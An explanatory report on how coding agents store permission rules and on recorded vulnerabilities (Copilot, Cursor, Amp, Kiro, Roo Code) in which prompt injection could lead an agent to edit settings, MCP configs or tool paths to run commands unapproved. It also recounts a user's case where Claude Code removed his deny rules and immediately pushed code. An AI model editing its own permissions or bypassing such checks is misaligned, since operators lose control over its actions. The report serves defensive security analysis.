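# Why coding agents could edit their own permission settings

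## What are a coding agent's permission settings, and where are they kept?

A coding agent is a language model together with the program that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Given a task such as fixing a failing test, the agent opens files, changes some of them, runs the test, reads the output and tries again if the test still fails. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The commands an agent runs can delete work, leak a password or publish unfinished code, so both products have permission settings, where a person decides in advance what the agent may do alone and what needs approval. These settings are mostly kept in plain text files, some of them in the same folder as the code the agent edits.

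### How the harness decides on a tool call

The model produces text and cannot read or change a file by itself. That text can include tool calls, which are structured requests to use a tool, for example to read a file, replace lines or run a command. The program around the model, called the harness (or "runtime" in some sources), receives each call, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. Since no call takes effect without the harness, the harness is the natural place to check tool calls.

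The check compares the call with rules that the operator has written. The operator is the person who runs the agent, usually a developer at their own machine, though in a company an administrator may write some of the rules. Anthropic gives Claude Code three kinds. An allow rule lets a matching call run without approval, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule refuses the call. Each rule names a tool and can narrow it further, so that `Bash(git push *)` covers only those shell commands that begin with `git push`, the command that sends code to a shared repository. ("Bash" is the tool that runs shell commands.)

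Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. More specific rules don't take priority, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. For example, if an operator denies all commands of `aws`, the program that controls Amazon's cloud services, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still refuses to run `aws s3 ls`.

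Many calls match no rule, and for these the harness applies a default for the type of tool. Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* (May 2026 edition), an agent can read files without approval but needs approval to run shell commands or modify files. Harmless shell commands on a built-in list, such as those that list a folder or print a file, also run without a prompt.

The operator can change this baseline by choosing a permission mode. In Anthropic's Manual mode, the harness prompts the operator before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A mode for accepting edits lets the agent create and change files in its working directory without a prompt, which suits people who prefer to review all the changes at the end. A bypass mode drops nearly all prompts but still enforces deny rules, and Anthropic recommends it only inside an isolated container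 or virtual machine.

A model can now answer permission prompts in place of a person. Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code by default starts interactive terminal sessions in "auto" mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of the operator. With some exceptions, the written rules apply first and immediately resolve any call that matches one, the harness allows read-only actions and ordinary edits in the working directory, and most other calls go to the classifier. Codex has a comparable option that sends approval requests to a separate reviewer agent, which OpenAI describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant."

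In all of these arrangements, ordinary program code checks the agent's actions against the rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, not the model. Writing "never push to the main branch" in the prompt or in a file of standing instructions will influence what the model attempts, but it doesn't change what the harness permits.

The separation matters because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a file, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction. A coding agent reads a lot of text that its operator did not write, and some of it may come from people who want the agent to misbehave. If such text leads the model to propose a harmful call, a deny rule that matches the call will still stop it, because the harness applies the rule regardless of why the model proposed the call.

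The same rules cover tools from MCP servers, which are outside programs that give the agent extra tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A server might let the agent control a web browser or query a database. Claude Code includes the server's name in the name of each of its tools, so an operator can write one rule for a single tool or for all of the server's tools.

A rule like this controls the tool call itself but has much less control over what the call starts. Guidance from the University of Vermont distinguishes two ways to access the same files. The built-in file tools run inside the Claude Code process, while the shell tool starts other programs that open files themselves, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The usual remedy for the shell tool is a sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on what a process can read,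 write or reach.

UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* divide the subject into what the agent can touch and when it must ask for approval. The sandbox determines the first, and the approval rules mostly determine the second. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the operator turns it on, according to the slides. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that when Codex runs locally, its sandbox is on from the start, with network access off and the agent typically limited to the workspace, the project folder in which it is meant to work.

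### How an approval becomes a rule

If the model tries to run a project's tests with `npm test` and no rule covers the command, Claude Code in Manual mode shows the command and prompts the user to approve or reject it. The options in the prompt Anthropic reproduces include a plain yes, a no, and "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *".

If the user answers with a plain yes, the command runs once and the harness stores nothing. If the user answers "always allow", the command runs and the harness also writes an allow rule for `npm test *` into a file named `.claude/settings.local.json`, normally at the top of the project's repository. Any later command that begins with `npm test` then runs without a prompt, in this session and in future ones, from any subfolder of the repository. A saved approval is an "always allow" answer that the harness stores as a rule for later actions. OpenAI's *Running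 Codex safely* describes a similar choice for Codex users, between approving an action once and approving that type of action.

Claude Code offers to remember an answer only when the prompt can show everything that the new rule would allow. If the operator approves several commands joined into one line, Claude Code stores a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five, so those parts can run in other combinations without new approval. Approvals for editing files last only until the session ends, and it does not save them in the settings file.

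The harness writes to a file of permission rules during normal work. Installing Claude Code does not create any settings file, and many operators will first get a local one by saving an approval rather than by writing it in an editor. The harness writes to the file because the operator answered a prompt, not because the model made a tool call, though the file would look the same either way.

### Where the rules are kept

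Claude Code reads permission rules from several places, which differ in who they affect and who normally writes them. The table is based on Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*. In it, `~` means the user's home folder, and paths that begin with `.claude` are inside the project.

| Place | Where it is | Whom it affects | Who normally writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User settings | `~/.claude/settings.json` | One person, in every project on the machine | The operator, by hand or through a menu |
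| Shared project settings | `.claude/settings.json` | Everyone who works in that project | The team, which commits the file with the code |
| Local project settings | `.claude/settings.local.json` | One person, in one project | The operator by hand, and the harness when it stores a saved approval |
| Managed settings | A system folder, a device policy or an online admin console | Everyone to whom an organisation deploys them | An administrator |
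| Current session | Options given at startup | One session | The operator |

Managed settings are rules that an administrator sets and ordinary settings cannot override. On Linux, for example, Anthropic specified in June 2026 that their file goes in `/etc/claude-code/`. Writing to that folder normally requires administrator rights. The user file and both project files belong to the developer's own account.

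When a setting has different values in different places, Claude Code chooses between them in this order of priority: managed settings, the session's options, local project settings, shared project settings and user settings. It merges lists of permission rules instead, so allow rules in a project file add to those in the user file rather than replacing them. A deny rule at any level overrides an allow rule at any other level. An organisation that wants stricter control can make its managed settings the only source of permission rules.

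The shared project file arrives with the code, so a developer who copies a stranger's repository also copies whatever allow rules the stranger wrote. According to Anthropic, Claude Code therefore holds those rules back until the operator accepts a dialog that lists them, but applies deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict. The local project file normally skips this step because Claude Code treats it as the operator's own. The exception is when the version-control system git tracks the file, since it might then have come with the repository too. Skipping the dialog is reasonable for a file that the operator or the harness wrote, but it depends on one of them having written it.

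Claude Code watches its settings files and reloads them when they change, so a new permission rule usually applies to the session already in progress. The harness also keeps its own file, `~/.claude.json`, which records, among other things, the folders the operator has trusted and the MCP servers they have configured. Rules, modes, trusted tools and saved approvals make up the agent's permission state, which is all the stored data that determines what the agent may do without asking.

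In June 2026, OpenAI's *Config basics* placed an operator's personal defaults for Codex in `~/.codex/config.toml`, a file in the home folder, outside any project. Two of its entries correspond to the two questions in the UT Austin slides. `approval_policy` controls when Codex pauses to ask, and `sandbox_mode` controls how much of the disk and network its commands can reach. With the values `on-request` and `workspace-write`, commands can write within the workspace, and Codex asks before an action that needs to go beyond it.

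A project can also have its own `.codex/config.toml`. Codex loads that file only if the operator has marked the project as trusted, and its settings then override those in the personal file. An organisation can add a requirements file that rules out particular settings, such as never asking for approval. Both products therefore have personal, project and administrator settings, and both now give their settings folders some protection against edits by the agent.

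### An invented agent with five kinds of action

The example here is a simple, imaginary agent, because real products have too many modes and exceptions to make a clear one. The agent can do five kinds of thing, with one rule for each.

| Kind of action | Rule | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file in the workspace | Allow | Runs the call |
| Edit a file in the workspace | Allow | Runs the call |
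| Run a shell command | Ask | Waits for the operator |
| Use the network | Ask | Waits for the operator |
| Push code to the shared repository | Deny | Refuses the call |

The policy is sensible. Reading is harmless enough, and the operator can inspect or undo edits before anyone else sees them. Commands and network access can have effects outside the project, so a human reviews each one. The operator never allows the agent to push, because that would put unreviewed work in front of colleagues. This agent has no sandbox or permission modes, and its harness treats all files in the workspace alike.

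An operator asks the agent to repair a function that miscalculates dates. The model proposes to read the file and then to correct the function, and the harness carries out both calls. When the model proposes a shell command to run the tests, the harness pauses for the operator's approval. The operator is tired of these prompts and chooses "always allow", so the harness stores an allow rule for the test command beside the original five. The tests pass, and the model then proposes to push the result, but the harness blocks the push.

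The harness reads all these rules, including the rule against pushing, from a single text file in the workspace, next to the code. The agent may edit any file in the workspace without asking, so the rules also allow it to edit the rules file. Should the harness treat that edit like the correction to the date function, or like a change of permission that only the operator can make?

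## In which recorded cases did an agent change its own permissions?

In the summer of 2025, security researchers reported that four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Amp and AWS Kiro) could, without a person's prior approval, write to settings files that affect their own permissions. All four have since received fixes. The researchers worried that attackers would use prompt injection to make an agent change these settings. In 2026 a Claude Code user, Roli Bosch, described a similar change that happened during ordinary work, without an attacker.

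Johann Rehberger, who publishes security research as Embrace The Red, reported the weakness in several of these products. In August 2025, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* described the general pattern. If an agent can write files and change its own configuration or security settings, an attacker may be able to run commands on the developer's machine (remote code execution). Rehberger thought the pattern was fairly common and easy to overlook.

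### A setting that applied before the user could review it

Copilot's agent mode works inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. VS Code required the user's confirmation before it ran tools with serious effects. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, also from August 2025, describes these confirmations as the main defence against prompt injection.

The agent saved each file edit to disk immediately, so that it could work through several files step by step, and the user then chose whether to keep or undo it. This order is usually harmless for program code, but VS Code reloads its settings files whenever they change, so a new setting could take effect before the user had looked at it. GitHub identified the immediate saving as the core of the problem.

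VS Code had a setting that automatically approved every tool call, and a project could turn it on in `.vscode/settings.json`, a file inside the workspace. According to GitHub, Rehberger reported that an attacker could get the agent to turn this setting on, and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported a similar weakness. The attack required a user in agent mode, text containing the attacker's instructions, and a model that followed them. Shell commands would then have run without a prompt. The harness would have applied its rules correctly at both steps, since the original rules let the agent edit a file in the workspace and the edited rules let it run the command.

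The weakness is officially listed as CVE-2025-53773 in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), which Microsoft published on August 12, does not mention a settings file. It classifies the weakness as command injection, in which outside input ends up in a command that a program runs, and rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10. The only affected product it lists is Visual Studio 2022 before version 17.14.12, a different editor from VS Code. The connection to the VS Code settings file comes from Rehberger's post, which has the CVE number in its title and is listed in the entry's references. GitHub's post confirms his finding but doesn't give the number.

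VS Code added its protection in stages. According to GitHub, by late August the agent needed the user's confirmation to edit files outside the workspace. This protected the user's personal settings but not the project's settings file, which is inside the workspace. Version 1.104, released on September 11, required confirmation before edits to sensitive files in general. According to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the default list covers common system folders, files outside the workspace and dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which usually hold configuration. Users can change which file patterns need confirmation, but the list of patterns is itself a setting, so the check also has to protect the file that contains it.

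The same release renamed the setting that approves every tool call. Microsoft did not carry over the old values, so anyone who wanted the setting had to turn it on again, and VS Code now showed a warning before it first took effect. Microsoft said it made these changes because users had enabled the setting without thinking about the consequences. The warning should also help if an agent changes the value, because a person sees it before the change first takes effect.

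In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that an attacker could bypass VS Code's protections for sensitive files, and a companion advisory covered the Copilot Chat extension. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* now warns that the confirmation prompt is not guaranteed to prevent changes made by commands or other tools, and that modes which approve actions automatically can bypass it.

### A check on editing but not on creating

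Cursor, a code editor derived from VS Code, let its agent write most files in the workspace without approval. The agent needed approval to edit existing dotfiles, including configuration files, but not to create new ones. If a project had no `.vscode/settings.json`, the agent could therefore write the whole file without approval.

The CVE Program's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable prompt injection via Editor Special Files* (2025) records this gap as CVE-2025-54130, published on August 5. It classifies the weakness as improper authorization, meaning the software does not properly check whether an action is allowed. An attacker would have needed a successful prompt injection and a project that did not yet have the settings file. Many projects have no settings file, because editors don't need one in every project, so the second condition was easy to meet.

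If both conditions held, the attacker could run code on the developer's machine without the developer's approval. The record describes the file as a "sensitive editor file" whose contents could cause code to run, but does not state that it held Cursor's own approval rules. The case is therefore less direct than Copilot's, where the setting itself controlled approvals.

Creating a settings file can have the same effect as editing one, because the editor reads the contents either way. Cursor's check depended on whether the file already existed, so protection was weakest in projects with no saved settings. The record lists 1.3.9 as the fixed version but doesn't describe the change. The natural fix would be to require approval for creating these files as well as editing them.

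GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has a similar record from the same day for `.cursor/mcp.json`, with the same missing check and the same fixed version. This file lists the MCP servers that Cursor starts. Each entry can start a program, so the file grants power even though it isn't called a permission file. In October 2025, GCVE listed another Cursor weakness involving prompt injection and `.code-workspace` files, which can also contain settings.

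### Lists of approved commands that the agent could extend

Amp is a coding agent built by Sourcegraph. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that the agent could edit its own configuration to add shell commands to its allowlist or to add an MCP server that ran an attacker's code. Rehberger noted that the model might also make such changes without any prompt injection. He found the weakness in early July 2025 and reported it to Sourcegraph, which he says fixed it promptly.

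The Amp case rests on Rehberger's account, and it is harder to tell what the fix changed. Amp replaced its list of shell commands with rules that cover any tool and its arguments, so a rule can make Amp ask before it uses a tool on particular files. But *Tool-Level Permissions*, Amp's announcement of the new rules, doesn't present them as a response to Rehberger's report. Amp has since begun to move its permission behaviour into a plugin.

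Amp's *How We Think About Permissions* argues that restrictions on file edits are unnecessary because Git makes a wrong edit easy to undo. This argument is reasonable for ordinary code but much weaker for a file of permission rules, because the altered rules can let a command run before anyone notices the edit. If that command sends a password to a stranger, restoring the file does not undo the leak. Amp's rules are also part of the user's settings, which may not be under version control.

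Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services (AWS), kept its list of approved shell commands in `.vscode/settings.json`. According to Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, the agent could write to that file without confirmation, so it could approve commands that the user had not. It could also add MCP servers in `.kiro/settings/mcp.json`.

AWS's security bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 7, 2025) acknowledges that instructions injected into Kiro could lead to code execution through its settings files, without human confirmation. This applied both in Autopilot mode, where the agent works with little interruption, and in Supervised mode, for users who want more control. AWS described the precondition as "local system access", but Rehberger presented it as indirect prompt injection, which implies an easier attack, since attackers would only need to get the agent to read their text.

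AWS had released the fix in version 0.1.42 on August 1, two months before the bulletin. With that version, Kiro asked for confirmation before these changes, but only in Supervised mode. The bulletin describes no equivalent for Autopilot. It also lists 0.1.42 as the affected version, though AWS probably meant the versions before it.

In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (September 24, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison described a new finding by Rehberger that an attacker could trick several agents on one machine into changing each other's configurations. Willison wrote that "sensible agents" had locked down their ability to modify their own settings. A product that protects its settings only from its own agent would not prevent this attack.

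Kiro's protection was also incomplete. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) disclosed that versions before 0.11 did not do enough to stop the agent from writing to files that can cause commands to run. In July, Intezer (2026), a security company, reported that Kiro protected other paths but could write to the MCP settings file in the user's home folder without approval. The 2025 report had concerned the MCP file inside the project. AWS has deployed a fix for the home-folder flaw too, according to the security analyst Brendan Smith in *AWS Kiro Flaw Turned Hidden Web Text Into Code Execution*. A vendor that protects settings one path at a time has to find every path that matters, and AWS missed one that served the same function as a path it had covered.

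### A change made to help the operator

Bosch (2026), in *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, describes a session in which Claude Code removed two of his deny rules and then pushed code to two repositories. He was using the agent to prepare contributions to open-source projects, and had blocked `git push` and web access so that he could review everything before it left his machine. He had set up these rules by telling Claude Code what to block, and it had edited its own settings to add them.

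When two contributions were ready, Claude Code told Bosch to approve the push when prompted. No prompt appeared, because the deny rules still applied. Bosch replied that he needed to know how to change the settings, even temporarily, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now."

Bosch's sentence can be read as a question about how to change the settings himself, or how to use a shell command to give the agent full permission. It can also be read as a question followed by an instruction, with "just do the bash" as the instruction to make the change. Claude Code took it as an instruction. It said it would remove the two rules so that he would get prompts instead, deleted them from `~/.claude/settings.json`, and immediately ran both push commands. Afterwards it offered to restore the original settings.

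If Bosch's message was an instruction, it authorised a larger change than the agent made, since he offered full permission and the agent removed only two rules. He would still have some reason to complain, because Claude Code had said that the prompts would return and his account mentions none before the pushes. If the message was a question, the agent removed a safeguard without being asked and immediately did what the safeguard was meant to prevent. Bosch is inconsistent on this, first writing that he didn't ask for the change and later treating the ambiguity of his message as the main point.

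Bosch argues that the agent should have asked which he meant. He also blames the design, because the agent could edit its rules with the same tool it used on source code, so the limit held only if the model chose to respect it. A better model might have asked, but the harness would still have had no separate decision from the operator to rely on. The edit would look the same whether or not he had requested it, and the agent had written to that file at his request before. Anthropic says an operator can add or remove rules directly through Claude Code's `/permissions` dialog, even while the agent is working.

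This is one user's account, and it omits some details that would help explain the event, such as which permission mode Bosch was using. The mode affects whether Claude Code requires approval before editing a file. Bosch also runs a group that studies how language models handle constraints, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

He cites two earlier user reports that Claude Code did not respect its permission rules, one from November 2025 on macOS and another from January 2026 on Linux. He says that both users were deliberately testing the permission system and that Anthropic closed the November report. His own case came up during routine work. Together, the reports make it less likely that he misunderstood a single session, but they are still user reports and provide little evidence of how Claude Code behaves for most people.

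### Why the records do not give a frequency

The records are good evidence of how the products were designed, because one confirmed case is enough to show that a version of a product let its agent change a settings file. For Copilot, Cursor and Kiro, a vendor or an official record confirms that the agent could do this before a person had decided whether to allow it.

The recorded cases are poor evidence of how often agents changed their own permissions. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the CVE Program's records for Copilot and Cursor. But it made these assessments within about a day of publication, so they cannot rule out later attacks or earlier ones that nobody had noticed.

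Counting the records would not show how common the weakness is. The Copilot and Cursor records classify it differently, so a search for one category would miss the other product's records. Cursor has two records for one missing check, while AWS's 2025 bulletin gives no CVE number for the Kiro weakness. Some behaviour may never get a record. Before its own research on coding agents, NCC Group, a security consultancy, found it hard to tell which attacks vendors considered "by design" and which they would accept responsibility for fixing.

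Settings files don't help much in finding out whether an agent changed its own permissions. A saved approval looks the same as a rule the agent added, so the operator would need a log of the session to tell them apart. A temporary change is even harder to find. If Bosch had accepted Claude Code's offer to restore his rules, his settings file would have looked the same as it did before the pushes.

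## Which files count as permission settings?

Permission settings include more than the files labelled "permissions". In the recorded cases, Copilot's settings file had a switch that turned off approvals, and Kiro's had a list of approved commands. Cursor's `.cursor/mcp.json` held no permission rules, but an agent that could write to it could still get a program to run without anyone's approval.

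As a working test, a file belongs to the permission state if changing it lets a later action run without the check that would otherwise apply. The file counts if the harness would have prompted the operator or refused had the agent openly proposed that action as a tool call, but the edit lets it run anyway. In the invented agent described earlier, the rules file counts because deleting the rule against pushing lets the next push through. The file with the date function seems not to count, since the harness still prompts the operator about commands and refuses pushes after the edit.

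### Two records about Roo Code

Roo Code is a coding agent that works inside VS Code. It kept each project's MCP configuration in `.roo/mcp.json`, a workspace file whose entries could name any command. In versions before 3.20.3, an attacker could use the agent to write a harmful command to that file, according to *CVE-2025-53098 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database.

The attack worked only if the attacker could get instructions to the model, for instance through prompt injection, and the user had MCP enabled (the default) and automatic approval of file writes turned on (off by default). The user had therefore agreed to unattended edits, but not to unattended commands, which are a broader permission. Editing the MCP file let the model run commands unattended too, so that file counts as a permission setting.

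Roo Code 3.20.3 added a separate opt-in for automatic writes to its own configuration files, including everything in the `.roo/` folder. Users could then let the agent edit code unattended without also letting it edit its configuration.

Sources disagree on how severe the vulnerability is. NVD's description calls it moderate because of the preconditions, while *Roo Code Vulnerable to Potential Remote Code Execution via Model Context Protocol* (2025), the official CVE record from MITRE, scores it 8.1 out of 10, or high. Intruder, which tracks vulnerabilities, lists a score of 5.9, or medium. The 5.9 score counts only loss of confidentiality, while the 8.1 score also counts damage to the integrity and availability of data. GitHub supplied both scores and updated the record four days after publication, so 5.9 is probably the earlier figure. The higher score seems more accurate, since a command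 running on a developer's machine can usually change and delete files as well as read them.

MITRE's *Roo Code allows Potential Remote Code Execution via .vscode/settings.json* (2025), numbered CVE-2025-53536, appeared on July 7, ten days after the first record. In Roo Code versions before 3.22.6, an attacker who could submit prompts to the agent could make it write to VS Code's settings files and cause code to run. The attack again required the user to have approved file writes in advance. Its severity score is also 8.1.

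There were several ways to do this. The record gives one example, a setting that tells VS Code which program to use for checking PHP syntax. The setting exists because developers install PHP in different places, and it doesn't mention agents or approvals. But VS Code starts whatever program the setting names, so changing the setting can have the same effect as adding a command to the MCP file.

The `.roo/` opt-in had not solved this problem because the PHP setting belongs to the editor. Protecting the editor's `.vscode` folder did not cover all of the editor's settings either. NVD's *CVE-2025-58372 Detail*, from September 2025, concerns `.code-workspace` files, which can also hold settings and tasks (commands the editor stores and can run for the developer). Until version 3.26.0, Roo Code did not protect these files in the same way, and a harmful task could run automatically when the user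 reopened the workspace. An agent's permission state can therefore include files that belong to other programs, and its developers have to know what those programs do with them.

### Ranking the files by how directly they grant power

The kinds of file differ in how many steps separate an edit from an unapproved action. The table starts with the kind that needs the fewest.

| Kind of file | What a change can do | When it takes effect |
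|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and modes | Remove the check itself | At the next tool call that the rule or mode covers |
| Trusted-tool lists, such as MCP configuration | Start a program and give its tools to the agent | When the harness or editor loads the list |
| Agent hooks | Run a command, and in some products approve a tool call | At the next event that triggers the hook |
| Editor tasks and tool paths | Make the editor run a program | When the editor opens the project or needs the tool |
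| Repository hooks | Make git run a script | At a git operation, such as a commit |
| Shell start-up files | Run commands in the developer's shell | When a new shell starts |
| Instruction files | Influence what the model proposes | When the model next reads them |

Rules and modes come first because the agent can benefit from changing them without the help of another program. Saved approvals belong in the same row. When a Copilot user chooses "Always Allow" for a terminal command, VS Code adds the command to the approval list in the user's settings, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

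The extra step can be very small for MCP configuration. Once a user has trusted a project in VS Code, the MCP servers in its configuration can start without a separate trust prompt. Microsoft's *AI settings reference* also lists an experimental setting that starts servers automatically when their configuration changes.

An agent hook is a command that the harness runs at a set point, for example before each tool call. In Claude Code, a hook can also approve a call in the operator's place. Such a hook has the same effect as an allow rule, so hooks could reasonably be moved up to the first row. Microsoft classes tasks, hooks and MCP server commands as "executable configuration" and tells users to check all of it before trusting a project.

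Repository hooks and shell start-up files are further down because they run only when someone uses git or starts a shell, but they can do as much damage. When a developer opens a terminal, the start-up file runs with the developer's own rights. Its commands don't pass through the agent's harness, so even a deny rule cannot stop them.

Instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` normally don't count as permission settings, because the harness still checks whatever the model proposes after reading them. Microsoft likewise says that instructions guide the model and are not an enforcement boundary.

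### What current products list

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists protected paths that ordinary allow rules in Claude Code are not meant to let the agent edit. The list includes files from every row of the table except the last. It covers Claude Code's own settings folder and MCP configuration, the settings folders of two families of editor, the `.git` folder, the files of several tools that manage git hooks, and about a dozen shell start-up files. It also covers configuration for package managers, build tools and a text-search program, but not `CLAUDE.md`.

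Anthropic says the purpose is to prevent accidental corruption of repository state and Claude's own configuration. That explains `.git` and `.claude`, but not shell start-up files. The membership test explains those files better, because changing one can make another program act later without a prompt.

The equivalent list for Codex is much shorter. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Profiles* (2026), the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only in a workspace the agent can otherwise write to. Codex needs fewer entries partly because its sandbox typically keeps the agent inside the workspace, while a developer's shell start-up files are normally in the home folder. This doesn't protect editor settings inside the workspace, but operators can make those read-only themselves, as an example profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* does for `.devcontainer/` and similar settings.

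OpenAI's developers added `.codex` to the read-only folders when they were preparing to let repositories carry their own Codex configuration, according to the message on that code change, which labels it a feature. A project's `.codex` folder had little effect before Codex read configuration from it. Each time developers make a product read a new configuration file, they have to decide whether that file should be read-only too.

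A third list, in Snowflake's *Permission modes*, covers more of the project. It requires approval by default for edits to editor settings and `.git`, and also to `package.json`, several kinds of project file, and `build.rs`, a program that Rust's build tool runs before it compiles the rest. The list also includes `.env`, but probably for secrecy or to avoid breaking something, since that file usually holds passwords and keys. Anthropic's list has neither `package.json` nor `build.rs`.

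### Does the set have an edge?

If a build script counts as a permission setting, every source file could arguably count too. An agent that isn't allowed to run a command could write it into a test and wait for the developer to run the tests. Reviewing edits afterwards does not prevent this. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that running the application or its tests uses the changed files even while the edits await review. On this view, the whole project is permission state, and an agent that couldn't edit it could do no work. Norm Hardy, who named the confused-deputy problem, made the related point that compilers cannot list every sensitive file.

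A person normally decides whether to run source code, and the objection doesn't account for this check. A developer who starts the tests knows the tests will execute the project's code and can read the agent's changes first. With the PHP setting, the developer opens a file only to read it, and the editor starts a program they never chose to run. Configuration that the harness or editor acts on automatically therefore counts as a permission setting, while source files that a human chooses to run do not.

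This is also a practical place to draw the line. Writing source code is the agent's job, so requiring approval for every edit would remove most of its usefulness, but most tasks need few changes to hooks or tool paths. Source code can still be dangerous, because many developers run tests without reading the changes, and a harmful test can do as much damage as a harmful hook. Limiting that risk requires review or a sandbox, since protecting the settings doesn't address it.

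Whether a file counts as a permission setting is less clear when choosing one action also triggers another. A developer who runs `npm install` wants to install the libraries a project needs, but npm also runs any installation scripts named in `package.json`. Once a user turned on automatic approval, Roo Code ran `npm install` without asking because the command was on its default list of approved commands. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-58374 Detail* (2025), a malicious repository's script could therefore run without the user's approval. Roo Code fixed this in version 3.26.0.

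In that case the script came with the repository, but a script written by an agent would have run the same way. That is a good reason to put `package.json` on a protected list, as Snowflake does. The drawback is a prompt whenever the agent adds a library or changes a version number, which are ordinary parts of programming. Leaving the file off the list is defensible if the harness asks before it runs the commands that use it. Repository hooks raise the same difficulty, since the developer chose to commit and may not know that a hook exists. But agents rarely need to edit hooks, so protecting them adds few prompts.

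Saved approvals can make source files count as permission settings, because they remove the human decision that had excluded those files. The operator of the invented agent saved an approval for the test command, so the harness now runs the tests whenever the model proposes it. The tests call the date function, so a command placed in that function would run without a prompt, even though the harness would have required approval if the model had proposed the same command directly. The date function therefore counts as a permission setting once the saved approval exists.

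Which files count as permission settings therefore depends on the rules already in force, because approving a command also approves whatever it executes, including files the agent can edit. Claude Code partly accounts for this when it enters auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions. It suspends rules that effectively allow the agent to run any code, such as one that allows every Python command, but keeps narrow ones, such as a rule for `npm test`. The `npm test` rule doesn't limit what the tests contain, so an operator who saves such an approval should treat it as permission to run code the agent has written.

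Instruction files are harder to exclude when a model decides which calls to approve. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier reads `CLAUDE.md`, although tool results are removed from its input so that hostile text in a web page or source file cannot manipulate it directly. If new text in `CLAUDE.md` led the classifier to approve a call it would otherwise have blocked, the file would count as a permission setting. Anthropic's documentation doesn't show how easily that could happen, so `CLAUDE.md` is best treated as a borderline case in auto mode and as only an influence on the agent in Manual mode.

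The classifier also makes other ordinary data work as permission settings. For example, it trusts the project's git remotes, the addresses git can send code to. Before Claude Code version 2.1.200, it also trusted remotes added during the session, so adding an address to the repository's list made it a trusted destination. Claude Code now trusts only the remotes that existed when the session started. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from changing where pushes go by adding or redirecting a remote, unless the user has named the new one.

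## Why were the settings put where the agent could write them?

Editors already kept settings in project folders, teams wanted to share them, the agent ran under the developer's own account, approvals had to be saved in a file, and users wanted the agent to help with configuration. Vendors document some of these causes as purposes or features. The rest are inferences from how the products work, since vendors rarely explain why they put a file where they did.

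### Settings that already lived in the project

Some code editor settings differ between projects, such as how far to indent a line and which program checks the code for errors. VS Code stores these in `.vscode/settings.json`, inside the project, and did so for years before it had an agent. During those years, normally only the developer edited the file, and there was little reason to protect it from someone who could already change the code and everything else on the machine.

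Copilot's agent mode, which GitHub still called new in August 2025, stored its approval setting with the editor's other settings. Kiro stored its list of approved commands in the same project file. Habit seems to explain these choices, but this is an inference, because neither Microsoft nor AWS appears to have given a reason. The inference is fairly strong for products built on VS Code, which accepts most settings from a project file unless their author restricts them. It is weaker for Claude Code, which began as a terminal program with no editor settings to extend, although its user and project files resemble VS Code's.

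Anthropic tells teams they can check permission settings into version control to share them with every developer in an organisation. In September 2025, it described the list of allowed MCP servers as part of the settings that engineers check into source control. Git tracks only files inside a repository, so a team that wants to share its rules along with the code has to keep them in the project folder.

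A 2026 course at the University of Maryland shows why a team would want to share a settings file. One developer has approved the test program on her machine, and the shared file gives her teammate the same rule without "clicking 'allow' forty times". The course also has the team commit a deny rule for a file that holds a database password. Everyone who copies the project gets that restriction too, so sharing can make an agent safer as well as less annoying. But sharing only requires that people can edit and commit the file, not that the agent can write to it.

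### One account, and a file for saved approvals

A coding agent normally runs under the developer's account because it needs the developer's tools, files and access. The operating system decides who may write to a file mostly by account, so it treats the agent's edits like the developer's. This cause is an inference from the design, though Anthropic documents one effect of it, which is that a deny rule for a file does not stop a Python script from opening the file directly. Moving the rules out of the project would not have solved this problem, since Bosch's deny rules were in his home folder and Claude Code edited them there.

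The harness also had to write rules itself to save approvals. Anthropic documents that these go into the local project file, `.claude/settings.local.json`, which suits the purpose because Claude Code tells git to ignore the file the first time it writes to it. Claude Code also uses this file to record how the operator wants the sandbox to handle approvals, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Anthropic says that operators using the VS Code extension can instead save an approval to the project's shared file, which changes the rule for the whole team.

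Claude Code needed to store approvals somewhere, but not necessarily inside the project. It keeps its record of trusted folders in the home folder, with a separate entry for each project, and could have stored approvals the same way. It probably used the local file because that file already had the right format and a place in the order of priority, but this is also an inference.

### Users who want the agent to do the configuring

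Settings files are awkward to write by hand. Claude Code's use strict JSON, a data format in which a single extra comma is an error, and the permission rules have their own syntax. An agent that routinely edits structured text can easily help, and Anthropic supports this. Anthropic says that if a settings file is broken when a session starts, Claude Code offers to fix it "with Claude's help". It also says that when the agent tries to edit its own `.claude` folder in a mode that asks the user for permission, the prompt can include an option to allow such edits for the rest of the session.

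Users ask for this help to tighten their rules as well as to loosen them. Bosch had Claude Code write the deny rules that it later removed. For loosening rules, the training site StudioMeyer describes an add-on that scans past sessions, ranks the commands the user approved most often and drafts allow rules for them. In that description, users still paste the rules into the file themselves.

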